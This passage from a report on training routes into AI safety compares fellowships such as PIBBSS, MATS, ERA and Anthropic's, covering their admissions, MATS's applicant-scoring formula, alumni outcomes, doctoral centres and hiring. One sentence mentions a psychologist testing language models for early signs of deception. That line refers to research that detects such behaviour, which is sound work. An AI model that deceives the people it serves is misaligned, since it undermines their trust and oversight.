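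In an appeal for funding, PIBBSS presents both projects as successes and notes that Shai's was the year's most upvoted research post on two AI safety forums. PIBBSS had supported about 50 fellows by then, and a fair judgment of the programme would need to include the unsuccessful projects. One fellow from 2023 reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience don't transfer directly to AI, and that some might not produce anything useful there.

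### Who gets into the other fellowships

PIBBSS is small compared with MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which places fellows with mentors at AI companies, research organisations and government institutes. Other programmes include ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, and those run by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The table compares them using the organisations' own accounts, from MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) and from ERA's *Alumni outcomes*.

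| | Fellows so far | Whom it takes | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | More than 73 | Researchers at PhD level or above, or with comparable experience | Jobs in government, AI companies and universities |
| MATS | 446 before summer 2026 | Undergraduates to senior professionals | About 80% work in AI safety or security, and about 10% co-founded an organisation |
| ERA | More than 200 | Undergraduates to mid-career officials | A list of selected alumni |
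| Anthropic | More than 200 | People with quantitative backgrounds, with or without a PhD | More than 65% published, and more than 35% joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI | First cohort | Computer scientists, social scientists and others | None until after February 2027 |

None of these programmes requires a degree in machine learning. Anthropic, which began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, says its fellows don't need a PhD or previous experience in machine learning, and that physicists and mathematicians have done well. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) gives strong Python programming as the main technical requirement and also lists a separate track in economics and policy. MATS expects applicants to already know the main arguments about AI risk.

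The mix of disciplines varies between ERA's cohorts. Of the nine technical researchers listed in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, two had trained in physics, one in medicine and neuroscience, and one in psychology. The psychologist, Scott Blain, tests language models for early signs of deception, using research on how people understand each other's minds. Most of the seven technical researchers listed in *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* came from computing or mathematics. Both cohorts also had lawyers and former government advisers working on AI governance.

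Programmes also differ in who chooses the research question. Anthropic's mentors propose projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. A psychologist there would mostly work on problems Anthropic had already identified. PIBBSS develops a project with each fellow around what that person already knows, so it is more likely to produce work like Weil's paper, but also work that nobody uses.

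### Machine-learning skill or expertise from elsewhere

People who run these programmes disagree about whom to select. Some favour applicants who can already train and test AI models, because they can contribute within a three-month project and suit the jobs that exist. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that technical organisations most wanted "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research.

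PIBBSS recruits people with deep expertise in another subject. It argues that established academics bring ideas the field lacks, and that they can soon supervise others, which would ease the shortage of mentors. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematics professor at Toronto and a 2024 fellow, planned to direct his own students towards AI safety. PIBBSS accepts that such people often can't build machine-learning experiments, so it pairs them with experienced engineers. It therefore uses collaboration to provide some of the skills that an interdisciplinary curriculum would try to teach.

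A field can use both kinds of people, so the two positions differ mainly on who should get the next place. Ryan Kidd of MATS, for instance, funded PIBBSS, and PIBBSS's reply in *Why I funded PIBBSS* shows that he valued its record of bringing in senior academics from outside computing.

#### How MATS scored distant experience

An unsigned analysis from May 2026, apparently an internal document for planning MATS's next intake, shows how a selection rule can settle this question. MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. For experimental research, it gave each applicant a combined score:

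$$\text{score} = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

Here $R$ is research skill, $T$ is technical skill and $S$ is soft skills, such as communication. $T$ is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The multiplier $m$ depends on how relevant an applicant's experience is to the projects they applied for. It is 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

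Two invented applicants, scored out of 10, show the effect.

| | Neuroscientist | Machine-learning graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Research skill | 9 | 7 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 4 | 8 |
| Software engineering | 5 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 7 |
| Soft skills | 8 | 7 |
| Score if experience is directly relevant | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Score if experience is distant | 5.7 | |

The neuroscientist would come out slightly ahead if MATS treated all research experience alike, but falls well behind once their experience counts as distant. The rule resembles a pivot penalty that applies before the person has started. It may be justified, because research skill in one subject doesn't fully carry over to another. MATS couldn't yet say whether it is, since mentors hadn't rated the summer 2026 fellows when the analysis was written.

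MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, part of the same analysis, examined scores on a standard coding test in three earlier cohorts. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78% of the time. Yet among the fellows, test scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of their work (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02).

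The result suggests that a programme gains little by preferring an excellent programmer to a good one, which leaves more room to select for knowledge of another subject. Coding skill may still matter, because mentors rated only people who had been admitted. Nearly all of them may have programmed well enough that the remaining differences didn't matter. Someone who could barely program might still have failed.

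Applications as a whole were only a little more informative. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, test scores, education and reviewers' marks together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, each with fewer than 70 people. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that earlier publications were the strongest predictor of whether fellows in the two latest cohorts went on to publish. That mildly supports PIBBSS's decision to choose more experienced researchers, though it doesn't show which subject they should come from.

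### What the alumni figures leave out

MATS's figure of 80% has some outside support. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, only 31 of them from PIBBSS. It estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profit organisations. But the sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and someone who has gone back to biology has less reason to mention it. If the profiles cover half of the alumni, and only half of the others work in AI safety, the true share would be 65%.

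About 20% of ERA alumni later did another fellowship of this kind, compared with 10% of PIBBSS alumni and 7% of MATS alumni. A second fellowship may be useful training, or it may mean that the first didn't lead to a job.

Working in AI safety is also hard to define. In an earlier MATS survey, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one of those two also worked on alignment. Whether such a person counts as a success depends on one's opinion of Anthropic. The company's own statistic is similarly hard to interpret, because a fellow who joins Anthropic might otherwise have taken a safety job somewhere else.

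Publication rates aren't comparable either. MATS reports that 75% of the 36 people in a 2024 extension of its programme published their results, but it counted forum posts and computer code as publications. Of those who published, 57% had work accepted at a conference, which is about 43% of the whole group.

The programmes have no control groups, so selection effects could account for much of their apparent success. Alumni who answer surveys also tend to be the successful ones. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. For many of them, the credential may have been as useful as the training.

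MATS is in a good position to measure its own effect. It put about 63 applicants on a waiting list for summer 2026, and following them would cost little, as the Burroughs Wellcome Fund's comparison of its own applicants showed. According to MATS's analysis, ranking the best applicants precisely is largely guesswork, so filling the last few places by lottery would hardly lower the quality of those admitted.

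### Doctoral centres

Doctoral centres are the other main route, and they take much longer than fellowships. In Britain, the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, at King's College London and Imperial College London, trains PhD students in AI safety as a group. Each student earns a doctorate, which university departments recognise and which a three-month fellowship does not offer.

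A doctorate in a closely related subject doesn't always replace a fellowship. Lennart Wachowiak, who works on explainable AI, robotics and how people interact with AI, joined ERA's winter 2026 cohort as he was finishing his PhD at the centre. Jazon Szabo earned a PhD at King's in pluralistic alignment, which concerns AI that must serve people with different values, and then did three fellowships: LASR, MATS and ERA. These are only two cases, but they suggest that fellowships provide contacts and experience that even a relevant PhD may lack.

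The closest precedent for a doctoral centre in AI safety is probably IGERT, whose graduates collaborated outside their discipline only about as often as other PhDs did. IGERT cost at least $100,000 per student. PIBBSS estimates that one more fellow costs about $30,000, but, as with the Russell Sage institutes, someone else has already paid for the fellow's earlier training.

Doctorates are also slow for a field that changes this quickly. A student who started in September 2022 chose a topic before ChatGPT existed and would typically finish in 2026. A student who planned to study the flaws of one model would have had to start again several times. A good supervisor can adjust the topic along the way, and topics such as human judgement or the philosophy of science may not need adjusting.

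A postdoctoral post is a compromise between a fellowship and a doctoral centre. Principles of Intelligence offers two-year positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, for research on the mathematical foundations of AI. These positions suit mathematicians who have already learned one subject properly, and they keep a university career open.

### Jobs outside universities

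Most evidence on interdisciplinary careers concerns universities. Non-profits that test AI models don't have to meet a psychology department's standards when they hire, so disadvantages in faculty hiring and tenure may matter little to someone who never applies for a university post. But part of the pivot penalty seems to come from lost expertise, which would be a disadvantage with any employer. Someone who spends three years writing forum posts for a non-profit may also find it hard to return to a psychology department.

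Safety organisations hire in ways that exclude outsiders. The managers MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely praise their students. A neuroscientist with excellent letters from other neuroscientists may therefore have no reference that these employers find useful. One recommendation from a respected safety researcher could help a candidate more than several months of coursework, and a fellowship is an obvious way to get one.

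Experience in other fields doesn't make it easy to move into AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and technology described it as the most complicated career change they had made. The shortage of supervisors makes the move harder, because organisations that can't train new staff have to hire people who don't need training.

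Jobs building safety measures into products at the leading AI companies require years of software engineering, and the companies tend to fill them with their own engineers. Scientists from other fields have a better chance of getting research jobs. In governance, employers want people who know how governments work. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) lists policy experience among the hardest things to find and reports that one to three years of it is enough. A lawyer or civil servant may therefore need only a short course on AI, whereas a psychologist who wants to run technical experiments needs considerably more training.

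#### When AI writes the code

AI systems now write much of the code for research, which should help people who know a subject well but program badly. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd on The Cognitive Revolution, described coding agents as starting to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. According to *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, an applicant with no machine-learning experience on their CV got into MATS's autumn 2026 cohort, in a group run by OpenAI's safety team. One case can't show that the barrier has fallen, but it does show that a lack of such experience no longer always rules an applicant out.

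The managers MATS interviewed a few months earlier drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing. They expected demand for junior programmers to fall within two to five years, and expected more demand for judgement about which research is worth doing. Most of the technical organisations also expected to place more value on "Connectors", people who start new lines of research, within two years.

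A psychologist can now use an AI system to build a working experiment in an afternoon, but may not notice that the test questions were also in the model's training data, which would invalidate the results. As in the computational social science courses, checking the work now matters more than writing the code. This weakens the case for requiring strong engineering skills from every applicant, but newcomers still have to understand how models learn and how tests of them go wrong.

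If Connectors do become more valuable, programmes like PIBBSS should benefit. MATS's *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) concluded that Connectors take a long time to develop and need extensive study and debate. A new graduate is unlikely to become one in three months, so a programme would do better to recruit people who have already led research in another subject.

These are employers' forecasts, though, and MATS says it hasn't formally checked how accurate its 2024 report proved. The interviews date from late 2025, and AI systems have become much better at programming since then. A student choosing what to learn now risks spending a year on engineering skills that AI may soon make unnecessary. Statistics, experimental design and thorough knowledge of one subject look like safer choices.
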